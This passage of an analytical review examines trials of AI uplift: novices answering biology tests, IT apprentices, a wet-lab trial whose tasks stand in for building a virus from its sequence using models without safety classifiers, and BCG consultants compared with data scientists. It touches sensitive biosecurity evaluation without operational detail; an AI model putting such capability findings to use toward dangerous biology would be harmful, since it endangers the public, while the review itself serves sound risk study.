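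The small number of people is a bigger limitation. The six written tests contain 206 questions, and with one or two participants for each, the ten people produced at least about 400 answers, but answers from the same person are not independent evidence about people in general. If the benefit of AI varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average benefit across ten people would have a standard error of 15 / √10, or 4.7 points, however many questions each person answered. The 95% interval would extend about 11 points either way. Gains of 23 and 31 points would still be clearly distinguishable from zero, but a gain of 8 would not.

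The coding results are more fragile because only about 15 people attempted each task. The study's most eye-catching number, a 61-point difference on the gene-fragment task, may depend on a single person. If that task was marked as solved or not solved, the two averages would fit seven successes among nine people with AI and one among six people without it. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives that gap a P value of 0.04. If one of the seven had failed, the P value would have been 0.12.

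The ten were new to biology, but some participants in both cohorts had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts. People without that experience might have gained less from the same models.

Some of the answers were also online. The full questions of Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench are public, and a few participants came across the exact questions they were working on. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked people not to look up answers for LAB-Bench. It is hard to tell which group the public questions favoured, because both groups could search the web and the models' training data may have included the questions. The largest gains on the written tests do not depend on these two benchmarks, so the main finding would hold without them.

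Someone in the control condition could also have opened a chatbot on their phone, which would make the measured uplift too small. The researchers could see every message sent to a model through their own platform, but nothing outside it. They argue that cheating was unlikely because most of the people taking the written tests worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers. But that arrangement also gave people little reason to keep working on a hopeless question, and participants could end a task once they felt they had made no progress for half an hour. If people gave up sooner without AI, that would add to the measured uplift, which would then partly reflect persistence as well as knowledge. A trainee at work might give up just as early, though, in which case the extra persistence is a real benefit of having the AI.

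Even so, the true effect on the written tests is probably not zero, because the gains are several times larger than the plausible errors and appear on tests with different topics and formats. We can be much more confident that AI assistance raises scores than we can be about the exact multiple.

### More often right, and surer of it

A person is well calibrated if their confidence matches their results, so that answers they give with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Neither group in the trial was close to well calibrated. When participants said they were 100% confident, those without AI averaged a score of about 0.35 and those with AI averaged about 0.45. The AI group scored higher at every confidence level above 40%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was better calibrated.

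This comparison is between people who felt equally sure, but AI also changed how many people felt sure. The AI group's ratings clustered between 90 and 100, while the control group's spread across the scale. If, out of 100 answers each, the AI group felt certain of 60 and the control group of 20, then at the accuracies above the AI group would be certain of 33 wrong answers and the control group of 13. An employer who lets staff act whenever they feel certain could therefore see more mistakes after introducing AI, even though the answers staff feel certain of are more often right.

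All-or-nothing marking explains some of the overconfidence in both groups, because a participant who understands most of a question can still score zero. Both groups were marked the same way, so the marking can't explain why the AI group felt more confident than the control group.

The AI group also gave the tasks clearly lower difficulty ratings than the control group, whose ratings mostly fell between 8 and 10 on a ten-point scale. Finding a task easier has a drawback for beginners, because a sense of difficulty is often their only warning that an answer needs checking.

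### The IT apprentices

The trial by Brosch and colleagues improves on the biology study by having 673 participants and assigning AI access at random. According to the plan registered in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials (*New Technologies and Productivity*, 2025), each apprentice drew a lot for a computer that was either logged in to ChatGPT or cut off from the internet. The two groups sat in separate rooms where a school had the space. Everyone first did a ten-minute task without AI, to measure their ability, and then three 20-minute tasks in random order.

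One of the three tasks was at the level of the apprentices' final examination. The other two went beyond their curriculum and resembled work that a newly hired software or network engineer might do. In *KI erweitert das Aufgabenspektrum angehender IT-Fachkräfte*, the German vocational training institute BIBB, which took part in the research, gives the examples of developing an algorithm to forecast purchases and planning a company's move to cloud computing. It describes some of this work as university level. The researchers checked that the tasks became more advanced by asking teachers to review them and by looking at the control group's performance.

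AI access raised scores on all three tasks by 26 to 44 percentage points of the maximum mark, and by 26 to 31 points on the two advanced tasks. Brosch and colleagues describe the effects as roughly a doubling, which implies that on the advanced tasks the control group earned about 30% of the marks and the AI group about 60%. Chance can't account for gains this large. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two equal groups from a sample of 673 would have a standard error of only 2.3 points. The apprentices also answered questions about each task afterwards without AI, and those who had used it showed no loss of understanding.

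Part of the gain came from apprentices who would otherwise have handed in nothing. In each of the two IT specialisms, AI increased the share of apprentices giving a substantive answer most on the task that the control group found hardest. A blank answer scores zero, so the average rises when more people attempt a problem, even if their attempts are mediocre.

Among apprentices who submitted an answer, those with AI also scored higher. This comparison is not randomized, because AI changed who submitted, but it probably understates AI's benefit. The additional people who submitted with AI probably found the task hardest and lowered their group's average. So AI probably improved the answers as well as increasing their number.

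The team registered its plan four days before the trial began, but the finished study differs from it. The team planned to study 800 apprentices in three occupations, using ChatGPT Plus with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The paper reports on 673 apprentices in the two IT occupations and leaves out the planned group of clerks in digitalisation management. The AI group used the more expensive ChatGPT Pro. The plan also listed both completion time and correctness as measures of productivity, but the main figures are based only on marks. These changes are unlikely to have created the result, because the effects were large and in the same direction on every task.

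### What the apprentices would have done with a search engine

The 26 to 31 points are the difference between apprentices with AI and apprentices with no internet at all. Brosch and colleagues withheld the internet to match the final examination, in which apprentices prove their competence unaided. That comparison is sensible for measuring how far AI takes someone beyond what their qualification certifies. But no IT department works without the internet, so an employer deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT needs a comparison with people who can already search online.

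Suppose an apprentice planning a cloud migration would score 30 from memory, 45 with a search engine and 60 with ChatGPT. The trial would record a gain of 30 points, although ChatGPT adds only 15 to what the apprentice could already score with the search engine available at work. We don't know how much of the real gain a search engine alone would have produced. The 20-minute limit might favour AI, since it is long enough to get a complete draft from a chatbot but not to read much documentation. Given a whole day, someone with a search engine might close more of the gap.

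The control group had also lost a tool that most of them were used to. BIBB reports that 84% of the apprentices surveyed already used AI at vocational school and 77% at the company that trained them, although only 16% said their school taught them how to use it. Some of the control group may therefore have worked less well than people who had never relied on a chatbot. But this familiarity also makes the AI group's results more realistic, because they reflect how apprentices ordinarily use AI.

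*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* compared people using free ChatGPT with a control group that could use any resource except language models. The AI group did significantly better on average, and that gain can't have come from depriving the control group of information. The benefits were very uneven, however, and neither participants' grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who would gain most. The biology trial also let its control group search the web, and it found large gains on most tests. The apprentices' gain would probably have shrunk if their control group had been able to search, but these two trials make it unlikely that it would have disappeared.

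### Do people with less training gain more?

The apprentice trial only partly supports the common expectation that AI helps most where people know least. Brosch and colleagues found that gains tended to be larger on tasks where the control group did worst, but the largest gain came on the examination-level task, which the apprentices had spent years preparing for.

The apprentices were also not complete outsiders on the advanced tasks. They had never learned to design a forecasting algorithm, but they could read code and knew what a server does. The gain of 26 to 31 points therefore applies to people working just beyond their training. A film graduate facing the same task might gain less, because they lack the vocabulary to ask for the right thing, or more, because they have more room to improve.

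Brosch and colleagues interpret the result on the examination-level task as a sign that AI is most productive when combined with a worker's own knowledge. Another explanation is that examination questions are standard and well documented, so ChatGPT answers them better than open-ended engineering problems, regardless of the user's knowledge. Companies should keep training people in the basics if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, people with no training might gain just as much. Giving the examination-level task to people from outside IT, with and without ChatGPT, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

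## Does the gain carry over to hands-on laboratory work?

The apprentices and the biology participants handed in text or code, which a chatbot can also produce. Laboratory work has to produce something physical, such as a flask of living cells. The trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest public one of its kind, tested whether AI also helps novices with such work. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026.

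### Thirty-nine sessions at the bench

The 153 participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject, so many knew some theory, but their average score on a survey of laboratory experience was below 5 out of 30.

After everyone had taken the four-hour course in using AI, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group, using a public source of random numbers so that outsiders could check the draw. The groups worked in separate rooms for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group's models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The group also had GPT-5 for about the last two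 weeks.

The five tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, cell culture, DNA assembly, virus production and RNA measurement. The middle three were the core tasks and stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the tasks were independent of one another. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Staff gave no technical advice, but participants could try each task as often as they liked. Blinded assessors judged the samples.

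| Task | Control group (76) | AI group (77) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 passed (78%) | 63 passed (82%) | +4 points |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | +14 points |
| DNA assembly | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | −3 points |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | +6 points |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | +4 points |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | −1 point |

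The bottom row is the main outcome, and it shows no benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but chance could explain each of those differences.

DNA assembly seems to have held the AI group back, though the numbers are small. Of the 14 people in that group who produced virus, only four completed all three core tasks, compared with five of nine in the control group. Participants had to keep cells alive before they could start virus production, so the other ten in the AI group most likely failed at DNA assembly.

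Cell culture gives the best evidence of a benefit, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. The P values of 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for regular attenders come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Two-sided tests, which also allow for harm, would roughly double both values. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several tasks, which increases the probability of getting at least one low P value by chance.

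### Rules that changed along the way

Hong and colleagues also made two changes besides easing the standard for measuring liquids and lowering the pass mark for virus production. Before anyone had submitted a sample, they reduced the amount of DNA that participants had to produce. They also replaced their planned statistical test, which is unreliable when few people succeed. All four changes came before unblinding.

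But a change made in good faith can still affect the result. Virus production had a milestone and a final pass mark, which relied on different measurements. Ten people in each group reached the milestone, while 14 people in the AI group and 9 in the other group met the lowered final pass mark. The AI group's lead in the table therefore depends on which measurement we use, so I would not count virus production as evidence for either side.

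### What nine finishers can show

Nine people completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, each of them had about an even chance of being in the AI group, and at least four of the nine would be in that group about three-quarters of the time. The main result's P value of 0.759 is the probability of that outcome, not the probability that AI has no effect.

The 95% intervals are more informative. The interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 points in the control group's favour to 6.9 points in the AI group's favour. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut completions to about a quarter or more than doubled them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the AI group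 would have led by six to five.

The trial found no significant difference, and its results rule out the possibility that AI helped a large share of these novices to finish. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that AI would add about 22 points to the completion rate, and the interval excludes a gain anywhere near that size. Because so few participants finished, the trial had little power to distinguish a modest benefit from no benefit or slight harm.

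### Further along, and sooner

The AI group led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, but these leads amount to far fewer than 21 separate pieces of evidence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the fourth, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. The ordinal regression avoids this double counting and gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

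AI also saved time on the two easiest tasks. Half of the AI group could measure liquids accurately after about two days, compared with three days for the control group. Among participants who passed, the median number of attempts was five in the AI group and eight in the control group. In cell culture, half of the AI group had passed by day 31 and half of the control group by day 45. The groups showed no clear difference in speed on the other three tasks. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so these times partly reflect how they divided their days.

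The AI group learned to measure liquids faster, but the control group had eight weeks of unlimited attempts to catch up, so the final pass rates differed by only 4 points. Participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues had hours rather than weeks, which may be one reason AI made a larger difference there. Time to catch up can't explain the DNA assembly results, though, because most people in both groups never finished that task.

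### Combining the five tasks

Because each task produced so few passes, Hong and colleagues also combined all five in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They used a hierarchical model, which estimates the effect of AI on each task but treats the five effects as related. When few passes make a task's estimate noisy, the model pulls that estimate towards the others. The model also estimates each participant's general skill, so one capable person who passes four tasks does not count as four independent successes for AI.

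For a typical new task of the same kind, the model predicts a risk ratio of 1.42 with AI, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. For the three core tasks together, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, even though the AI group had one fewer finisher. This is because a one-person difference has little effect on the estimate, which also draws on results from the tasks where the AI group was ahead.

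A cruder calculation, which pools all five tasks, gives a smaller ratio of 1.15. The AI group had 150 of a possible 385 passes (39%), and the control group had 129 of 380 (34%). This ratio is probably lower than 1.42 because more than two fifths of all passes came from measuring liquids, where so many people passed without AI that the ratio could hardly rise. The 1.42 is a prediction about a new task and should not be quoted as the gain these participants made.

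Hong and colleagues chose the model behind the pooled estimate by how well it predicted data left out of the fitting. Three alternative models gave similar estimates, so the result does not depend on that choice. But researchers who add an analysis after a disappointing main result have more freedom in choosing their methods than those who follow a plan. Five tasks also give very little information about how much the effect of AI varies from task to task, which is needed to predict the effect on a sixth. The estimate is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that AI helped.

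The upper end of the interval is more useful, since a gain of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. That limit applies only to novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, because people will get better at using AI and developers will build better tools around it.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

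| Forecasters | Control group | AI group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 point | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' predictions came closest to the actual success rates, followed by those of the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But the virologists expected the smallest relative gain from AI, so their main mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do with or without it. They may have forgotten how hard cell culture is for beginners.

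The trial contradicts these forecasts less firmly than the table suggests. All three predicted gains exceed 6.9 points, the upper end of the trial's interval for the difference, so forecasters overestimated how many more novices would finish with AI. But the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, high enough to include all three predicted ratios, so they may have been right about the ratio.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

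That is a small revision for such a surprising result, possibly because the forecasters saw novices with chatbots as only one of many routes to an outbreak. Consistent with that explanation, they said their median estimate of the risk would only roughly double, to 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group finishing. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

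### What the participants thought of the help

Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues conclude that the AI group was reacting to the limits of the models rather than to the difficulty of the work. People in the control group could only imagine how AI would have helped, so they never saw it give a wrong answer.

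Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But the AI group divided its use among models from three companies, so YouTube could rank first even if more people preferred chatbots overall. The AI group also used AI more often than any one website, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. Still, it kept watching videos in large numbers even with the best chatbots of the time available, which suggests that video offered something the chatbots lacked.

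### Is the missing ingredient in the hands?

The results were surprising mainly because the models had done so well on written tests. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' scores on the same virology test more than fivefold, far larger than the gain on any task in the laboratory trial.

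A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through experience and find hard to put into words. *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the term to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes its laboratory form as muscle memory and sense memory, which scientists learn from hands-on mentors. If so, a chatbot trained only on text about laboratory work would have little of this knowledge to pass on.

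The results by task suggest that this was not the main obstacle. If it were, novices should have struggled most, and gained least from AI, on the tasks that depend most on touch and sight. Cell culture is one of these tasks, because people have to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the control group managed it without a teacher, and the AI group made its largest gain there. The AI group did worse than the control group only on DNA assembly, which begins with choices a person can make at a computer.

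Video may explain part of this pattern. Both groups had YouTube, and a film of someone handling cells can show what a written protocol leaves out. Years before chatbots became common, Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. If so, the barrier may once have been high, but the internet had lowered it for both groups before AI could make a difference.

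Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on laboratory inexperience for protection. They point out that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean any know-how an experiment requires. Such a broad term can explain any failure after the fact, so it is better to look at where people went wrong.

### Wrong advice at the computer

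Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) did this for DNA assembly in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and choose a suitable method for joining them.

According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had a plan that could have worked. Another 27 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and four had the right pieces but the wrong method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, a success rate of 41% for the practical part. The original analysis implied a rate of 21% because it counted all 56 people who had requested the correct pieces, so practical skill seemed to have stopped the other 44. But many of them had also requested other pieces and then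 used the wrong ones.

If perfect advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have passed instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. The control group's rate was 18%, so AI would have had a clear advantage. This estimate is optimistic, because people who recognised a good plan were probably also more capable in the laboratory. The counts also cover only the AI group, so we can't use them to judge whether AI improved or worsened people's choices.

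Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better than the older models did. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift than the forecasters' 7% implies.

Newer models still fail at larger versions of the problem, however. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that models had already overtaken people on the DNA assembly questions in *LAB-Bench*, the older set of multiple-choice tests, but adds that the human scores need careful interpretation. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) instead requires a complete design that would work in the laboratory, which is much harder than choosing the best of several answers because every part has to be right. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%.

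### Help that a beginner can't check

*BenchBench-Cloning* also shows why the same model might be more useful to a biologist than to a beginner. Given ten attempts at each of 50 planning tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once, but someone has to pick out the attempt that works. The models seldom failed for lack of basic knowledge, and an experienced molecular biologist would often catch their errors in a routine check. A beginner who can't make that check may carry out the faulty plan and blame their own technique when it fails.

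Hong and colleagues explain their results similarly. This explanation fits DNA assembly well, since a novice can't tell by looking whether a list of DNA pieces is right. In cell culture, by contrast, participants could see their cells dying and ask what to change, so bad advice was easier to notice.

Inexperience may not be the whole explanation, because trained scientists seem to run into the same limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Benchmarks may also leave out much of laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images.

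Participants might also have got more out of the models with better prompting. Some barely used AI in eight weeks, and a recorded 40% never uploaded a photograph, though the true share may be lower because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

Of these explanations, wrong advice has the most direct evidence, because the notebooks record what people did with the advice. But that evidence covers only one task. Nobody has yet traced the failures in virus production and RNA measurement in the same way, and practical skill may matter more in those tasks.

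### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics of the trial argue that novices are the wrong group to test when judging the risk of biological attacks. People with some training can ask better questions and spot bad answers, so they would benefit from a more capable model before novices do. By the time a trial shows that AI helps novices, it might have been helping partly trained people for years. Past attackers also had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

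This is a strong objection to treating the trial as proof of safety, but a weaker one to running it, because novices vastly outnumber trained biologists. A tool that made even a few novices capable would greatly enlarge the group of people to worry about. The METR article acknowledges that the trial addresses only one kind of threat and calls for pilot studies with experts. Those will be harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

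According to the article, the trial also supplied a missing baseline. Before it, nobody knew how many novices could do this work with the internet alone, and forecasts for that group ranged from the superforecasters' 8% to the virologists' 30%. If a later trial had found that 20% of novices finished with AI, that would have been a large uplift over the superforecasters' forecast but no uplift over the virologists'. The control group's result of five out of 76 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 15%, but it is low enough to show that 20% would be a real change.

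## Do assisted non-experts perform as well as trained specialists?

Critics of the laboratory trial would rather have tested AI on people with some training. Trained people can also provide an expert baseline by doing the same task as the non-experts. This baseline is the specialists' average score, which depends heavily on the conditions they work under.

In the forecasting example, professional data scientists averaged 78. They might have averaged only 70 with one hour instead of an afternoon, or 85 with a colleague to ask about an odd dip in the records. A flat fee gives a busy professional little reason to check a forecast twice, while an office worker who hopes to impress an employer may check it five times. Professionals who volunteer also differ from their colleagues, but it is hard to say in which direction, because some volunteer for the challenge and others because they have no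 project that week.

Short time limits, missing tools and weak incentives all lower the specialists' baseline, which makes the non-experts look better by comparison. Marking can favour the specialists instead if their colleagues wrote the answer key, since it may reward the methods their firm prefers.

### Consultants and data scientists at BCG

The most detailed comparison comes from the trial at the consulting firm BCG. In late March and early April 2024, Wiles and colleagues gave general consultants work that the firm would ordinarily assign to a data scientist. The AI group had about 20 minutes of training in using ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4. The control group had training of the same length in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant did two of three tasks, chosen at random, with up to 90 minutes for each:

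- Coding: write Python code to clean and merge two sales files, then find the five top customers.
- Statistics: correct a flawed plan for predicting who takes out a mortgage, interpret plots and work out probabilities.
- Prediction: use past international football matches to build a model of how predictable each match was.

For the yardstick, 44 of the firm's data scientists volunteered to do the tasks without AI. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an early draft of the paper, give the scores for each group. With the data scientists' average set at 100, they were:

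| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 37 | 86 | 49 | 14 |
| Statistics | 68 | 88 | 20 | 12 |
| Prediction | 57 | 74 | 17 | 26 |

ChatGPT closed more than three quarters of the gap in coding, over half in statistics and about two fifths in prediction. Among people who finished, it also cut about 9 minutes from the coding task and 14 from the prediction task.

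BCG's own account of the results, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, September 2024), presents them as evidence that workers can take on tasks beyond their abilities. It reports that consultants reached 86% of the coding benchmark with ChatGPT and 29% without it, but that 57-point difference doesn't match the reported gain of 49 points. The 29% appears to describe only consultants who had never written code. With ChatGPT, consultants who had never written code reached 84%, and the 55-point difference matches the draft's estimate for them.

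Consultants who were already comfortable coding came closest to the specialists. With ChatGPT, they scored 5 points below the specialists on coding and on statistics, and 20 points below on prediction. BCG suggests that coding teaches people to break a problem into parts they can check. That is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign coding experience, and people who learned to code may have been better at such problems before they learned.

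### What the yardstick measured

The coding score of 86 gives credit for each of ten steps, weighted by difficulty, so a high score doesn't mean the final answer was right. Wiles and colleagues had preregistered a stricter measure, whether the consultant named the right five customers. Of the 167 consultants who submitted the coding task with ChatGPT, only five (about 3%) did, and nobody in the control group did. The researchers therefore switched to partial credit. The switch makes sense for measuring uplift, because almost everyone failed the stricter measure, but the stricter measure matters more to an employer.

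The coding task also didn't test all of a data scientist's expertise. Participants received detailed guidelines on handling missing, junk and duplicate data, because the researchers wanted to test whether people could write working code rather than whether they knew which cleaning steps to take. BCG says most consultants had cleaned data before with tools that need no code, so they knew what a correct result looked like. The gap would probably have been wider with a vaguer brief or with people who had never handled a dataset.

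In the prediction task, the scoring method put the non-experts at a disadvantage. Several models can be equally valid, so Wiles and colleagues scored each consultant by the distance between their answer and the nearest answer from a data scientist. The data scientists automatically got perfect scores, because each one's nearest answer was their own. Another data scientist with a sound but unusual model would have lost points, so the 26-point gap includes ordinary disagreement between competent people. Scoring each of the 44 data scientists against the other 43 would have shown how much of the gap this disagreement explains.

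The grading of the statistics task may have favored the AI group. GPT-4 Turbo graded the free-text answers, and a data scientist checked the automated grading. A language model might give higher scores to prose written with help from a similar model, and the data scientists used for comparison had written their answers without AI help.

Incentives are harder to judge. *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reproduces the task instructions, in which BCG promised to tell consultants' career advisers if their answers ranked in the top half among people with similar resources. Taking part also counted as a contribution to their office. The consultants therefore had a real reason to try hard for three hours. A data scientist who volunteers to set a benchmark has less to prove and may stop once the work looks good enough.

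### Two versions and three head counts

In the draft, Wiles and colleagues wrote that consultants with ChatGPT performed "close to the level" of data scientists on two of the three tasks. In the later version, Wiles and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the consultants performed as well as data scientists. Boston University's page on Emma Wiles lists the paper under its later title as a 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

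The gains were almost the same in both versions (49, 20 and 18 points in the draft, and 49, 20 and 17 in the later version), so new data did not cause the change in wording. The draft had already rejected equality on statistics and prediction. The two statements are compatible because a group can be close to the specialists and still measurably behind them. The later wording is better because readers could easily take the draft's "close to" to mean "as good as". But the later version still reports that consultants with some coding skills did "just as well" as data scientists on coding and statistics, which the data can't establish.

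The number of participants also varies between accounts, because each counts people at a different stage:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Signed up and joined a group at random | 986 |
| Began the first survey | 573 |
| Submitted work for both tasks | 487 |

The later abstract gives 573 consultants, but the main results come from the 487 who submitted work. BCG's report gives 480 in one place and "more than 480" in another, probably the 487 rounded down. Each consultant did two of the three tasks, so each group's average score on a task is based on only about 130 to 175 people.

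Losing half the sample could distort the results, particularly if ChatGPT kept weaker consultants from giving up. Of those who began, 87% of the AI group and 83% of the control group submitted both tasks. Wiles and colleagues tested the effect of this difference with Lee bounds, which remove the surplus finishers from the group that has more of them, first assuming they were its best performers and then its worst. The gain in coding stayed between 47 and 56 points, so uneven dropout can't explain it.

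Lee bounds address selective attrition in the comparison between the two groups of consultants, but not in the comparison with the data scientists. Consultants who completed the study were probably more motivated than those who never started, so a typical consultant assigned the same work on the job might fall further short of the data scientists.

### Finding no gap and showing that there is none

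If a study finds no statistically significant difference between assisted non-experts and specialists, the two groups may perform equally well, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and weak data are not enough to reject it.

In the BCG trial, for example, the consultants using AI got a more favorable verdict on the task where they trailed the data scientists by more, because the data for that task were noisier. In coding, they were 14 points behind with a standard error of 8.3, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from 30 points behind to 2 points ahead. Because this interval includes zero, the draft describes them as performing "just as well" on this task. In statistics, they were 12 points behind with a standard error of 4.4, so the interval runs from 21 points behind to 4 behind, and the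 draft concludes that they were not as good.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two groups differ by a meaningful amount. Researchers choose a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference, and then test whether the data rule out a larger one. They usually run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the non-experts are worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that they are better by more than the margin. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. A manager deciding whether assisted consultants can stand in for data scientists needs only the first test, called a non-inferiority test, because consultants who did better would also be acceptable.

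These data don't show that the consultants perform within 10 points of the specialists on either task. The lower end of the 90% interval is 28 points behind in coding and just under 20 in statistics. A firm would have to accept scores that much lower before it could conclude from these data that the consultants were good enough.

The precision of the comparison depends mostly on the data scientists, who account for nearly nine tenths of its variance. The sample sizes in the draft imply that about 31 of them did the coding task, and its standard errors imply that their scores had a standard deviation of a little over 40 points. Thousands more consultants would have narrowed the 95% interval only from about 16 points either side to 15. If only three data scientists had taken part, the interval would have widened to roughly 50 points either side, and the study could have failed to detect a difference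 even if the consultants had done half as well.

The claim about consultants who could already code has the same weakness. They scored 5 points below the data scientists on coding, but the data scientists' average alone is uncertain by at least 15 points in either direction. The consultants could actually be 20 points behind or 10 points ahead.

The wide spread also means that the gap depends on which specialist is used for comparison. If some data scientists scored far below 100 in 90 minutes, many consultants with ChatGPT beat at least one of them. But a firm would usually give a difficult project to one of its better data scientists, and the gap would be much larger than 14 points for that person.

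### Did novices beat the experts in biology?

The most striking claim of this kind comes from the biology trial, in which people from fields such as English and film answered hard test questions with several models at hand. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI raised novices' performance "often to expert or super-expert levels". Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. These are the results on three of the four:

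| Test | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.277 | 0.222 | +5.5 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.310 | +10.3 points |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.325 | −7.2 points |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, but half an hour is not much time to look up an unfamiliar procedure, and a virologist at work would often ask a colleague.

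The experts would have closed the gap with one more correct answer in every ten questions about pathogens and one more in every eighteen about virology. An extra hour might well have been enough. It might also have changed little, since novices without AI hardly improved as their sessions went on, but those novices lacked the background to use what they found, and experts have it.

Zhang and colleagues already have the data for a fairer comparison. Participants wrote down their best answer every 30 minutes, so the AI group's answers at the first checkpoint could be compared with the experts' scores. If the novices were ahead by then, time could not explain their lead.

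The differences are also small for the amount of data. If novices gave about one AI-assisted answer per question, there were roughly 60 such answers in virology and 40 on each of the other tests. The novices' averages would then have standard errors of about 6 to 8 points, before counting the uncertainty in the experts' averages or the fact that all the answers came from the same ten people. None of the three differences is much larger than that. The evidence that novices did better than experts at virology is therefore about as weak as the evidence that they did worse at molecular biology.

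Under all-or-nothing marking, both groups got more than 70% of the virology questions wrong. A laboratory would not want to rely on advice from either group at that error rate.

Novices with AI and plenty of time scored in the same range as experts with little time and no AI. By contrast, novices with only the internet scored 0.051 on the virology test, less than a quarter of the experts' score.

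### How far from the job?

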